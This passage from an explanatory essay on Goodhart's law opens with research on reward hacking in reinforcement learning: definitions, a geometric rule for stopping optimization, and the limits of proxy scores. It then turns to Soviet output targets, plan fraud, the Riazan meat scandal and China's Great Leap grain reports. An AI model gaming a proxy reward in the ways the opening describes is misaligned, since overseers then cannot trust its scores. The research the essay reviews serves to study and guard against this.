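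Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the model before training, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this comparison, maximizing tonnage in Neth's example did harm only from the better of the two starting points. This definition is more useful to an overseer who wants to know whether training was worthwhile, but applying it requires knowing the true reward of both policies.

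### When to stop optimizing

Training improves a policy step by step, so an overseer could stop it before the damage starts. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when to stop. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. All the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of it the further it lies in that direction. The directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by some angle.

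The policy starts inside the solid, and training moves it in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches a face and slides along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may lead away from the true reward, which then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

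The overseer can use this slowing to decide when to stop. Suppose the overseer knows that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, it is at most φ + θ away from the true reward's direction, so the true reward can't fall as long as φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees. This is equivalent to cos φ ≥ sin θ, where cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by its largest possible value. If θ is 30 degrees, the overseer should stop when the gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum.

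Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They had generated the true rewards themselves, so they could calculate how well each policy did. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't show how often real training goes wrong. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, when the actual one would often have kept rising.

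A large language model has far too many possible situations to calculate these coordinates exactly, and estimates may be noisy and take a lot of resources. The rule also needs a limit on the angle, and if the overseer assumes one that is too small, the policy can end up as bad as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues point out that an overseer with an expensive way to judge the true reward, such as asking experts, could use it to estimate the angle directly.

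### Why the scores alone can't show the loss

Suppose two laboratories have scores that follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 2. In the first, quality has a variance of 1.9 and the error has a variance of 0.1. In the second, quality has a variance of 0.1 and the error has a variance of 1.9. Each laboratory picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers and sees a score of about 4.6. The first laboratory's answer has a quality of about 4.4, and the second's has a quality of about 0.2.

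The two laboratories' scores have the same average, spread and extremes. If each laboratory generates a million answers, the best score rises to 6.9 in both. Neither laboratory can work out which of the two it is by analysing its scores, however many it collects. Even an unusually high score could come from either a brilliant answer or a fault in the proxy.

A second proxy can help, provided it measures the same quality as the first and their errors are independent. Anything the two scores have in common then comes from quality, so their covariance equals the variance of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for a related reason. But the laboratory can't tell from the scores whether the errors are independent. If two reward models both overrate long answers, both will score a padded answer too highly, and the laboratory will take their agreement as confirmation that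 the answer is good.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down human goals as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how hard they optimize. The argument holds for an overseer who sees only scores, but it is weaker for one who can sometimes judge the result. For example, a ministry that can't define good steel can still have some axles tested.

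The ministry's results depend on which axles it tests. In the power-law example, 100 candidates chosen at random would probably show a close match between score and quality, and the overseer would feel safe. Candidates who score above 3 have an average quality of only 0.6, but just 1 in 14,400 scores that high, so a random sample would almost certainly miss them. An overseer who selects only the highest scorers has to examine the candidates selected, and a few of them would be enough to tell the two laboratories apart.

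## Soviet output targets and the quality of goods

For about sixty years, Soviet planners set output targets for factories across the economy. The targets mostly measured quantity. Officials knew that quality was suffering and tried several remedies, and their experience shows which ones failed and why.

### How a plan reached the factory

The US CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) describes how Soviet officials drew up a yearly plan. The Communist Party leadership set general priorities. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned these into output figures for goods that made up about 80 percent of the value of industrial production. It divided the figures among ministries and republics, which divided them among factories. Long bargaining followed over how much each factory would make and what materials it would get.

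Gosplan worked mainly in physical units, such as tonnes or metres, but a factory's target was more often a total in roubles, because a plant that makes pumps, valves and spare parts can't sensibly add them up in tonnes. Officials valued the goods at fixed prices so that a higher total would reflect more goods rather than higher prices. A factory's *success indicator*, the subject of Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), was the measure used to decide whether it had fulfilled its plan.

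The American economist Joseph Berliner drew on the accounts of Soviet émigrés for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). He found that factory directors' rewards and penalties depended mainly on whether they met their output targets, and less on planned profit and other goals. A director who had reached only 97 percent of the target as the deadline approached therefore had a strong reason to ship goods regardless of their condition.

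The pressure extended to the shop floor. *The Data*, a chapter of Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman's (1962) study of Soviet industrial growth, reports that more than three quarters of the people working in industry were on piece rates in 1955. Foremen earned rewards for their workers' output. Even a clerk who weighed coal earned a piece rate on the amount he recorded.

Officials received output figures quickly. Producers of steel, fuel and electricity telegraphed theirs every day or every ten days. Civilian factories had separate quality inspectors, but Soviet authorities admitted that these inspectors were generally ineffective. Customers could see defects, but goods were so scarce that they were often glad to get anything, and they didn't want to offend a supplier they would need again.

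### What managers did with each unit

Glass is the best-documented case. In the early 1930s planners set targets for the whole glass industry in tonnes, which made it easy to calculate how much raw material the factories needed. The factories made the thickest and heaviest window glass and tableware they could. This used up scarce alkali and worsened a shortage of glass. In April 1934 the government changed the unit to square metres for window glass and pieces for tableware. Window glass then apparently became thinner and thinner, until it averaged about 2 millimetres.

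*The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) retells this history as the economist Gregory Grossman traced it. By Grossman's account, 30 to 35 percent of the flat glass delivered to building sites arrived broken, partly because it was thin and partly because of careless handling. The change of unit makes this case unusually informative, since anyone with a ruler could check the thickness before and after. It still isn't a clean experiment, because the factories were struggling with a new process for making continuous sheets of glass, which also encouraged thick glass in the early years.

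Other targets in tonnes had similar effects. Nove's later books mention steel sheet and paper that were too thick, and Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 about heavy chandeliers. Where the plan for road transport was set in tonne-kilometres (the weight carried multiplied by the distance), lorries made useless journeys.

A target for total output also lets managers choose the mix of products. In 1954 the Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy beat its plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tonnes, but fell short by 155,000 tonnes on special steel sections, which were scarce, and by 85,000 tonnes on rolled wire. The Ministry of Machine Tools beat its plan for the total number of lathes and presses but missed its plan for the more important heavy types. The premier, Nikolai Bulganin, gave these examples to the party's Central Committee in 1955. The government had a separate figure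 for each category, so it could see the problem, but ministries still put the total first.

When targets were set in roubles, a factory could raise its total by charging more, without making more goods. Officials strictly controlled the prices of existing products, but a new product had no earlier price, and the factory could influence the one it got. The CIA describes managers who slightly altered an old product, charged much more for it and stopped making the cheap version. When a product really was new, the temporary high price meant to cover its development often became permanent. The rouble totals also included the cost of materials bought from other factories, so the same coal could count once as coal and again as part of the steel.

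Analysts found discrepancies by comparing rouble totals with physical quantities. The machinery industry supposedly fulfilled its plan for 1971–75, but in a sample of 20 kinds of machinery, only two reached their targets, and officials measured the output of both in roubles.

### Lower quality that no unit recorded

A factory could also make the same product, measured in the same unit, at lower quality. Before the revolution, soap contained about 85 percent fatty acids, its essential ingredient. Under the First Five-Year Plan, manufacturers replaced more and more of the fatty acids with cheap fillers, and the content fell to about 40 percent in 1930. Statisticians could correct for this by converting output into soap with a standard fatty-acid content, which chemists could measure, but they had no similar way to adjust shoe output for bad stitching.

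Lax standards did little to protect quality. In 1936 inspectors could class cotton cloth as defective only if a bolt of 35 to 40 metres had more than eight holes and seventeen stains. For woollen cloth the limits were 120 holes and 240 stains. A Soviet trade journal blamed the poor quality of textiles on "a race for quantity" and on regulations that covered up substandard goods.

When a buyer's agents did inspect goods, they found many defects. In the first nine months of 1956, agents of the Ministry of Agriculture sent back more than 15 percent of the farm machinery intended for shipment. At the Stalingrad Tractor Plant, 28 percent of the tractors of one model failed inspection.

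The targets were not the only cause of poor quality. In the 1920s, before the first five-year plan, Leon Trotsky had proposed a commission to hear complaints about industrial goods, and people soon sent it large numbers of leaking boots and knives that wouldn't cut. The commission found that galoshes lasted half as long as they had in 1913. Nove thought that an industry staffed by "half-trained ex-peasants" would spoil a lot of work under any political system. In 1957 a shoemaker complained in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that new shoes needed repair after two or three weeks. Officials at one factory agreed that the quality was poor but blamed their raw materials.

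Quality also differed widely between industries that all had output targets. Nutter and colleagues tell of a Western military attaché who admired Soviet anti-aircraft guns during an air raid and then broke a dozen Soviet matches trying to light his pipe. Gun factories had the best workers and materials and a customer with its own inspectors, while match factories got the workers and materials that were left. The targets therefore did the most damage where resources were short and the buyer was weak. Nutter and colleagues also find that complaints about many products tended to cluster when industry was struggling to meet its plans, as in 1956 and 1957, which fits the idea that managers sacrificed quality to meet output targets.

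### The giant nail

In a famous story about Soviet planning, a factory with a target for the number of nails makes only tiny ones. The planners change the target to weight, and the factory makes only huge ones.

The giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, usually dated to 1954. The nail hangs from a crane. Someone asks who needs such a nail, and the manager replies that it doesn't matter, because the factory has fulfilled its whole nail plan in one go.

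Nove told the story of the nail factory's changing targets in a British bank's review in 1956, without naming the factory. Nutter and colleagues quote the story and call it "classic, if apocryphal". In 1957 *Newsweek* placed the factory in Kuibyshev, a city on the Volga, but nobody seems to have produced a document or a witness to support the story. The giant nail comes from a cartoon, and the factory that switched from small nails to large ones may never have existed. The glass industry is a better-documented example of the same problem, because the decree that changed its unit has a date.

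### Why managers hid what they could make

Planners tended to set a factory's target above what it had already achieved. A director who revealed how much the factory could really make would therefore get a harder target the next year, as the managers at Heinz did after a good year.

The American economist Martin Weitzman analysed this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a factory gains one rouble for each tonne above its target and loses one for each tonne below. Next year's target rises by half of any excess this year, or falls by half of any shortfall. One extra tonne this year earns a rouble but makes next year's target half a tonne higher than it would have been. If the factory then returns to its usual output, the higher target costs it 0.50 roubles next year. The year after, the target is still a quarter of a tonne higher, which costs 0.25 roubles,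 and so on. The losses eventually add up to the rouble it gained.

The director gains only because the bonus comes first. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the later losses are worth 0.83 roubles today, so the extra tonne is really worth 0.17. In general, if the bonus rate is *b*, the target rises by a share *k* of the excess and the discount rate is *r*, then:

effective bonus rate = b × r/(r + k)

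A director who expects to change jobs soon cares less about future targets, which has the same effect as a higher *r*. If *r* is 1, the extra tonne in the example is worth 0.67 roubles. A ministry that raised targets but never lowered them would penalise extra output much more. For a factory that would otherwise just have met its target, the half tonne added to the target would then cost 0.50 roubles every year, or 5 roubles in total at a discount rate of 10 percent.

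The sensible course for a factory was to beat the plan by a little and keep some capacity in reserve. A planner who suspected this would demand more from every factory, including those with nothing in reserve. For those factories, the easiest way to produce the extra tonnes was to lower quality.

### More targets and harsher penalties

An obvious fix is to add a target for whatever managers are neglecting. By the early 1960s the authorities were setting about 30 targets for each enterprise. Before a reorganization in 1957, each enterprise regularly submitted more than a hundred reporting forms. One manager at the Ministry of Heavy Machine Building thought it essential to know how high the light bulbs hung in his factories.

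Adding targets didn't settle which one mattered most. The plan already had targets for the categories of steel that Bulganin complained about, and the ministry had missed them while exceeding the total. There were also far too many products to give each its own target. Nove remarked that a separate target for every type of nail would be "a glaring case of bureaucratic over-centralization". Every added target still had to measure something that officials could count.

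The government also tried punishment. A decree of July 1940 made producing defective goods a crime punishable by five to eight years in prison. Fifteen years later, Bulganin was still demanding severe punishment for people who neglected quality.

### The 1965 move to sales and profit

In September 1965 the Central Committee approved a reform proposed by the new premier, Alexei Kosygin, that drew on the ideas of Evsei Liberman, an economist in Kharkov. It cut the number of targets from 30 to nine and made sales and profitability the main success indicators. Officials had tried the idea in 1964 at two clothing factories, in Moscow and Gorky, and then at about 400 other enterprises.

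Under the reform, a factory would get credit for a coat only when somebody bought it, so the customer's judgement of quality would count. Rewarding profit would discourage waste. But customers' judgement matters only if they can refuse poor goods. The new rules allowed factories to return materials they didn't need, but a factory that returned poor steel might get no steel at all.

Profit depended on prices, which a central committee still fixed for hundreds of thousands of products. If the fixed price was too high for one kind of coat and too low for another, the factory gained by making the overpriced kind, whatever people wanted. The Soviet economist Fedorenko (1967), in *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, found it paradoxical that officials had accepted that they couldn't plan everything down to the last pin, yet still thought they could price everything.

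Fedorenko supported the reform but doubted the early figures in its favor. Profits at the reformed enterprises rose by almost 25 percent in 1966, but officials had moved the most efficient enterprises to the new system first, and he had no figures for how fast their profits had been growing before. Some of the early gains also came from one-time sales of surplus stock.

At one knitwear factory, lower costs accounted for 69 percent of the increase in profit, higher sales for 28 percent and a better mix of products for 3 percent. A factory can cut costs by wasting less wool or by using worse wool, and the profit figure does not show which it did.

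Fedorenko wanted factories to have more say over prices. That would have let prices respond to demand, but factories could also have overcharged customers who had no other supplier. The new products that the CIA studied show how factories used the influence they already had over prices. The Soviet leadership curtailed the reform after a similar loosening of control in Czechoslovakia alarmed it in 1968.

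### Paying for an honest forecast

In the early 1970s Soviet planners adopted a bonus formula that directly addressed the problem of hidden capacity. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses this formula. The planner proposes an output target, and the factory replies with a promise of its own. The factory earns a bonus for each unit by which its promise exceeds the planner's target. It earns a smaller bonus for each unit it delivers beyond its promise, and pays a larger penalty for each unit it falls short.

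Suppose these rates are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The planner's figure is 80, and only the director knows that the factory can make 100.

| Promise | Bonus for the promise | Adjustment after making 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | +2 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 110 | 9 | −4 | 5 |

The director earns the most by telling the truth and promising 100. Below 100, raising the promise by one unit earns 0.3 but loses the 0.2 bonus for over-delivering that unit, a net gain of 0.1. Above 100, raising it by one unit earns 0.3 but adds 0.4 in penalties, a net loss of 0.1. This holds for any planner's figure, as long as the rate for promises lies between the over-delivery rate and the penalty rate.

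If the director isn't sure how much the factory can make, the rates determine how cautious the promise will be. With the rates above, the director does best by promising an amount the factory has an even chance of producing. If the penalty were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the best promise would be one the factory had a four-in-five chance of meeting. A planner who needs reliable deliveries can therefore encourage more cautious promises by raising the penalty.

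The formula works less well if the planner bases next year's figure on this year's output, because a factory that reveals its capacity then earns smaller rewards later. With the same numbers as before (*k* at 0.5 and *r* at 10 percent), the reward for each extra unit promised and delivered falls from 0.3 to an effective 0.05. To prevent this, planners would have to commit not to use what they had learned, which will be hard for a planner who has just discovered spare capacity.

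The formula also gives the factory no reason to maintain quality. Suppose the factory can make 100 sound units or, by skipping the tests, 110 poor ones. The planner gets an accurate forecast as long as the factory delivers what it promises, but the factory earns 9 for promising and delivering the poor units, compared with 6 for the sound ones.

### What newspapers and émigrés could show

Much of the evidence for distortion comes from the Soviet press and from people who had left the country. Press reports could show that a practice existed and that the authorities cared about it, but not how common it was, because officials chose what to publicize. Nove warned that a burst of criticism might mean an industry was getting worse, that the leadership had decided to improve it, or even that someone wanted to discredit the minister. He added that Western firms would look worse if newspapers could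 print their private affairs.

Émigrés could describe practices that no Soviet editor would print, such as how a director kept capacity in reserve. But Berliner's material came mainly from the 1930s, and people who had left might have had unusually bad experiences or a grudge. Grossman, who worked largely from Soviet publications, thought that little of substance had changed by the 1950s, and a study of Hungary found similar behavior under a similar system. This agreement makes it hard to dismiss the émigrés' accounts as invented. But none of these researchers could count defects in the same factory with and without a bonus, as the secret inspectors in Fujian did.

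### How much the economy really grew

Soviet industry produced useful goods under the targets despite the distortions, and it made far more steel, electricity and machinery in 1970 than in 1950. To measure the increase, the CIA built its own index of industrial production. The agency used physical quantities where it could, combined them at constant prices and avoided counting materials twice.

| Years | Official growth per year | CIA estimate |
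|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| 1956–60 | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 1961–65 | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| 1966–70 | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| 1971–75 | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| 1976–78 | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The official figures were too high, but most of the growth they claimed was real. The overstatement was still large enough to make many missed targets look as if they had been met. From 1960 to 1979, industry met its annual growth target in sixteen of the twenty years according to official figures, but in only three according to the CIA's index.

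Soviet claims also contradicted one another. The official index implied that industrial production grew 36-fold between 1913 and 1958. In 1959 Khrushchev said Soviet industrial production had risen from 12.5 percent of the American level to 50 percent over the same years. Nutter and colleagues calculated that this implied only 18-fold growth, which they still thought was much too large.

Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, considers Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law. He compares three estimates of the economy's growth from 1950 to 1987. The official figure was 5.2 percent a year and the CIA's was 3.8 percent. Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who had attacked the official statistics, also estimated 3.8 percent, but with more of the growth in the early years and almost none by the early 1980s.

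Physical quantities don't measure quality, because a tonne of brittle steel counts as much as a tonne of good steel. The CIA's index could be too high for that reason, and because it had to use official rouble figures for some industries. It could also be too low, because it missed improvements, especially in machinery. Some goods improved while planners were counting tonnes. Between 1928 and 1937, for example, cement makers increased their output of the better grades faster than that of the poorer ones. The growth doesn't prove that the targets worked well, since the government was also investing heavily in new factories.

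Economists disagreed far more about the level of Soviet income than about its growth. Estimates of Soviet income per person in the late 1980s ranged from 12 to 57 percent of the American figure. Harrison attributes most of the spread among the non-Soviet estimates to economists' different allowances for the quality, variety and availability of goods, which they defended with personal experience, intuition and anecdote.

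## False reports of plan fulfilment in the Soviet Union and China

A Soviet manager who fell short of the plan could report goods that nobody had made. Russians called these *pripiski*, or "add-ons", and historians call the practice *plan fraud*. The incentive was strong, because a director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary.

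In *Forging Success*, written after the Soviet archives opened, Harrison (2010) supplemented press reports and émigré accounts with court and party records, which no censor had edited for the public.

### How cases reached the files

In July 1946 a secret decree ordered prosecutors to stop treating plan fraud leniently. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and officials sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them, covering 163 defendants. Harrison's other records come from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by members of the Communist Party. He found 88 cases from 1943 to 1962, involving 454 people, in which the commission considered plan fraud proven.

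A case entered these files only if someone noticed the fraud and reported it, and an official then thought it worth pursuing. In the late 1950s the control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year on all subjects and investigated about a tenth of them. The Russian justice ministry summarized only about a quarter of its 121 trials. Harrison suspects that officials favored serious or complicated cases. His later entry, *pripiski (plan fraud)* (2016), describes the selected cases as typical, but the false claims were so large that this is hard to believe. Where he could measure the false claim, it averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations.

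The files can't show how common plan fraud was, but they are better evidence of how managers committed it and who helped them, because party investigators sometimes wrote many pages about a single case.

### The methods, from safest to riskiest

A manager's safest method was to keep spare materials, land or workers off the books and use them when the plan was in danger. The output was real, but the manager lied about the inputs. One cotton farm in Uzbekistan inflated its yield per hectare by sowing undeclared land. This method needed no help from outsiders. Only five of the party cases involved it, and all five came to light because an insider complained about other abuses too.

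Reporting unfinished work as finished was riskier. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, told Moscow that it had completed its August plan. It didn't complete the plan until 15 September, which left less time for September's, and on the last day of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to make. The regional party secretary told the director to catch up by 5 October. The factory reported success on 2 October but didn't finish until 15 October. In the meantime it won third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew it didn't deserve the prize, began to grumble. Harrison thinks their grumbling probably exposed the scheme.

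Some managers never intended to catch up. They delivered substandard goods or invented work, such as lorry journeys that never took place. In the last days of 1960, Cheliabinsk's leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats as complete although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof. The residents were furious and the scandal became public.

The largest schemes were in farming, where a district could sell the same produce several times or sell produce that didn't exist. In November 1960 Ukraine was short of potatoes, and its government let farms meet their plans with certificates for potatoes that they would ship in the spring. Farms in the Ovruch district "sold" 2,000 tonnes this way for 680,000 rubles, or 340 rubles a tonne. In the spring they had no potatoes to send, so they bought back the 2,000 tonnes at the retail price of 700 rubles a tonne, for 1.4 million rubles.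 The farms lost 720,000 rubles, but their records showed they had met their sales plan. The state buyer's records showed 2,000 tonnes bought and resold at the correct profit, although nobody in eastern Ukraine got the potatoes.

In the Krasnyi Kholm district, northwest of Moscow, farms sent agents to buy butter and other dairy products in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns, then sold them to the state as their own produce. The state counted the same butter twice, and shoppers in those places had less to buy.

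### Why buyers and superiors went along

If a steelworks with a plan for 100 tonnes delivers 70 and reports 100, the planners may not notice for months, but the buyer is immediately 30 tonnes short. Any fraud involving deliveries therefore depended on the buyer not reporting the shortfall.

Buyers often agreed because they needed the seller's goodwill and feared worse treatment next time. They might also be unable to prove that the goods were poor. In the farm schemes, the buyer gained too, because a false sale helped to fulfil the buyer's own plan. Buyers were the people best placed to tell Moscow what a producer had delivered, but they had reasons to confirm the false figure.

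Local party and government officials were supposed to supervise the managers, but their own superiors judged them by the same totals. In Cheliabinsk, the party secretary who learned of the missing tanks helped the factory hide the shortfall. Officials like him made up about a fifth of those accused in the party investigations.

### Were large frauds rare?

Émigrés told Western researchers that nearly everyone made small adjustments, such as counting output from the first few days of July as June's, but that few people risked large lies. One former ministry official said that a serious person did not falsify reports because "everyone is checking up all the time." Researchers who interviewed different groups of émigrés over three decades heard similar accounts.

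Reports of small frauds seldom reached Moscow, so the many large frauds in Harrison's files don't contradict the émigrés. Harrison roughly estimates how many frauds the files miss by using surveys of scientists, in which 34 percent admitted to minor misconduct and 2 percent to fabricating data, a ratio of 17 to 1. If Soviet managers behaved similarly, and a third of major frauds came to light, only about one minor fraud in a thousand did. Nobody knows whether Soviet managers resembled scientists in this respect, so the figure is only an illustration.

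The émigrés may also have underestimated the large frauds, since most of them had held junior posts and the biggest schemes involved regional leaders. In the trials, Harrison found many cases with one or two defendants and several with six or more, but few with three to five. He infers that medium-sized groups were the hardest to catch because they had enough members to cover for one another, but not so many that someone was likely to talk. The gap might have other causes, but if he is right, some large frauds by groups of this size went undetected.

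### The Riazan affair

The best-known plan fraud took place in Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs it from party archives.

Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant roughly tripling its output. He turned to Riazan's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, whose region had reported a tripling of milk yields between 1953 and 1958. Local officials later admitted that they had falsified milk figures as well as meat figures. A region chosen for having the best reports may have inflated them.

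Riazan delivered 48,400 tonnes of meat in 1958. On 30 December its party conference promised 75,000 tonnes for 1959. Within days an official arrived from Moscow to ask for 150,000, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. Larionov agreed, *Pravda* put the pledge on its front page, and Khrushchev came to the region in February to praise it.

By October the region was running out of cattle. Larionov set up a "meat commission", which telephoned district officials late at night to demand hundreds of tonnes by morning. On 16 December 1959 Riazan announced that it had delivered all 150,000 tonnes. Investigators later worked out where the total had come from:

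| Source of the meat | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Riazan's genuine deliveries | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere and resubmitted | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted as delivered but left on the farms | 31,200 |
| Sales that took place only on paper | 16,800 |

Buying meat was legal, though it added nothing to the country's supply and cost the farms 237 million rubles. A government rule also let farms weigh thin cattle, count them towards the plan and keep them for fattening. Riazan counted some of these cattle twice and invented others. The paper sales were outright fraud and needed the help of farms, shops, procurement offices and accountants. Gorlizki thinks the investigators' figure for the paper sales is probably too low.

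Officials in Moscow could have discovered all this before the announcement. In October 1959 the deputy head of the Russian republic's statistical office noticed that Riazan claimed to have delivered about 26,000 tonnes in under ten days. He sent two officials to check, but recalled them when Larionov demanded it.

Larionov had meanwhile promised 200,000 tonnes for 1960. The region had already slaughtered much of its herd, and its collective farms owed almost 350 million rubles. By the summer he could no longer hide the fraud. He killed himself on 22 September 1960, just before Moscow was due to dismiss him. At a closed meeting in December, a member of the Soviet leadership said that the true figure was 60,000 tonnes. But Khrushchev had publicly praised the campaign, and the official account continued to credit Riazan with 102,000 tonnes by including meat the region had bought.

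Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, another farming region with a domineering leader and very high meat targets. Kirov also bought a lot of meat, about 37,000 tonnes in 1959, but its paper sales came to less than 1,000 tonnes. In Riazan, Larionov had kept and promoted the same district officials for years, and they trusted him to protect them. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, replaced 40 district party leaders in two years, in a region with 42 districts. Gorlizki concludes that Pcheliakov's officials didn't trust him or one another enough to commit serious fraud together. The comparison covers only two regions, but paper sales in Kirov stayed low in early 1960 even after Pcheliakov raised the target to 180,000 tonnes.

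### Equal cheating and the growth figures

In 1956 Nove argued that plan fraud need not distort estimates of Soviet growth. He saw no reason why managers should cheat more in one year than in another, an assumption that became known as the law of "equal cheating". Suppose output really grows from 100 to 105, and managers overstate it by 5 percent in both years. Reported output then grows from 105 to 110.25, which is still 5 percent. But if the overstatement rises from 2 to 5 percent, reported output grows from 102 to 110.25, or by 8.1 percent.

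Grossman complained that economists had accepted the assumption of equal cheating because it was convenient and they had no alternative. He and Stephen Shenfield, a British researcher who later interviewed former Soviet statisticians, suspected that managers lied more when plans were harder to meet.

Harrison's party files support the critics. The cases come in three waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. If stricter policing had caused the waves, the average case should have been smaller in peak years, because a crackdown brings in minor offences that investigators would normally ignore. Instead, the average loss was more than 10 percent larger for each extra case in a year. The control commission also admitted that it had neglected warnings about farm fraud in the late 1950s. This evidence makes it hard to argue that cheating was equal from year to year, but it isn't conclusive,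 because Moscow may have chosen bigger cases to investigate in some years than in others.

Harrison found no obvious economic shocks that would explain the waves, so Shenfield's explanation may be incomplete. Harrison suggests that managers also copied one another. A fraud looks safer when neighboring districts are getting away with it, but it becomes riskier once every district is trying it, because they can't all buy the missing meat from one another.

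False reporting probably has little effect on reported growth rates over several decades. A factory that counts October's tanks in September has fewer to count in October, and officials were supposed to correct the figures when they discovered a large fraud. Published meat output does show a slight fall after 1959. Figures for single years are less reliable, and Western estimates have the same problem because they relied on the same reports.

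### Grain reports in China's Great Leap Forward

Harrison argues that the false reports in Riazan did less harm than honest fulfilment of the pledge would have done, because the region didn't have to slaughter animals for the meat that it falsely reported. In China, false reports of grain led to deaths because the state collected grain according to the reported figures.

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialize China rapidly and organize the countryside into communes. He had just criticized or removed leaders who urged caution. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials competed to please him by reporting record harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare.

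Mao and his colleagues knew that some of these reports were exaggerated, but not by how much. In November, after allowing for exaggeration, the vice-premier responsible for agriculture estimated the year's harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million tonnes. The provinces had overstated their output by 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong, so no single discount could have corrected their figures.

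Mao worried about what to do with the surplus and proposed sowing less grain. The sown area fell by almost a tenth in 1959, and the harvest fell by 15 percent. But the government increased *procurement*, the compulsory purchase of grain for cities, exports and reserves, by at least 10 percent. It also exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside.

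Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, show that a grain shortage alone cannot explain the deaths. They estimate that after procurement in 1959, rural areas had an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to survive. The grain must therefore have been distributed very unevenly. They also found that more people died in provinces that produced more grain per person.

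Their explanation is that the government set procurement in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive provinces. Suppose the government takes whatever it expects a province to harvest above 250 kilograms per person. If it expects 400 kilograms per person from one province and 300 from another, the first owes 150 and the second owes 50. If both harvests then fall by a quarter, the more productive province harvests 300 kilograms per person and keeps 150. The other harvests 225 and keeps 175, so it has more to eat despite growing less.

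Since officials had falsified the harvest figures, Meng and colleagues estimated harvests from weather, soil and other data that nobody was known to have manipulated. They checked the pattern of deaths against the 1990 census, where a severe famine shows up as few survivors born just before or during it. By their rough calculation, inflexible procurement accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. They cite a study by James Kung and Shuo Chen that attributes about 16 percent to the political zeal of provincial leaders, who handed over too much grain. Other researchers put more weight on the priority the government gave cities, the movement of farm workers into industry, or waste in communal kitchens.

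Fan and colleagues agree that procurement didn't respond to the harvest in 1959 and 1960, but they blame false reports rather than a rigid system, since procurement followed the harvest in every other year from 1954 to 1962. After floods in 1954, for example, the government cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes. To find out who knew about the famine, they compared two flows of grain. The central government decided how much grain left each province, and it didn't favor the hardest-hit provinces until 1961. Provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages, and they were already sending more to the worst-hit areas in 1959.

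This suggests that provincial officials knew more than the central government did, but the evidence is indirect, since leaders who knew about a famine could also have chosen not to act. A few officials reported grain shortages in 1959, and the central government told them to find their own solutions. It was badly informed, partly because it had made bad news dangerous to report and did little with the reports it received.

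### Punishment and whistle-blowers

Most of the people convicted under the 1946 decree went to prison, and four were sentenced to death. By June 1947 prosecutors were finding so few new cases that the Russian justice minister asked permission to stop reporting on plan fraud. But the party files show that managers kept cheating, with another wave of fraud over the next few years that peaked in 1952.

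Between such campaigns, the party was lenient. In four out of five proven cases, the worst penalty was a transfer to another post. Harrison found no relationship between the size of the fraud and the punishment. Experienced managers were hard to replace, and their superiors had often taken part in the fraud. Punishing a manager for missing an impossible plan might also have meant admitting that it was impossible. After the Riazan affair, the party expelled five leading regional officials, but prosecutors charged nobody in the region.

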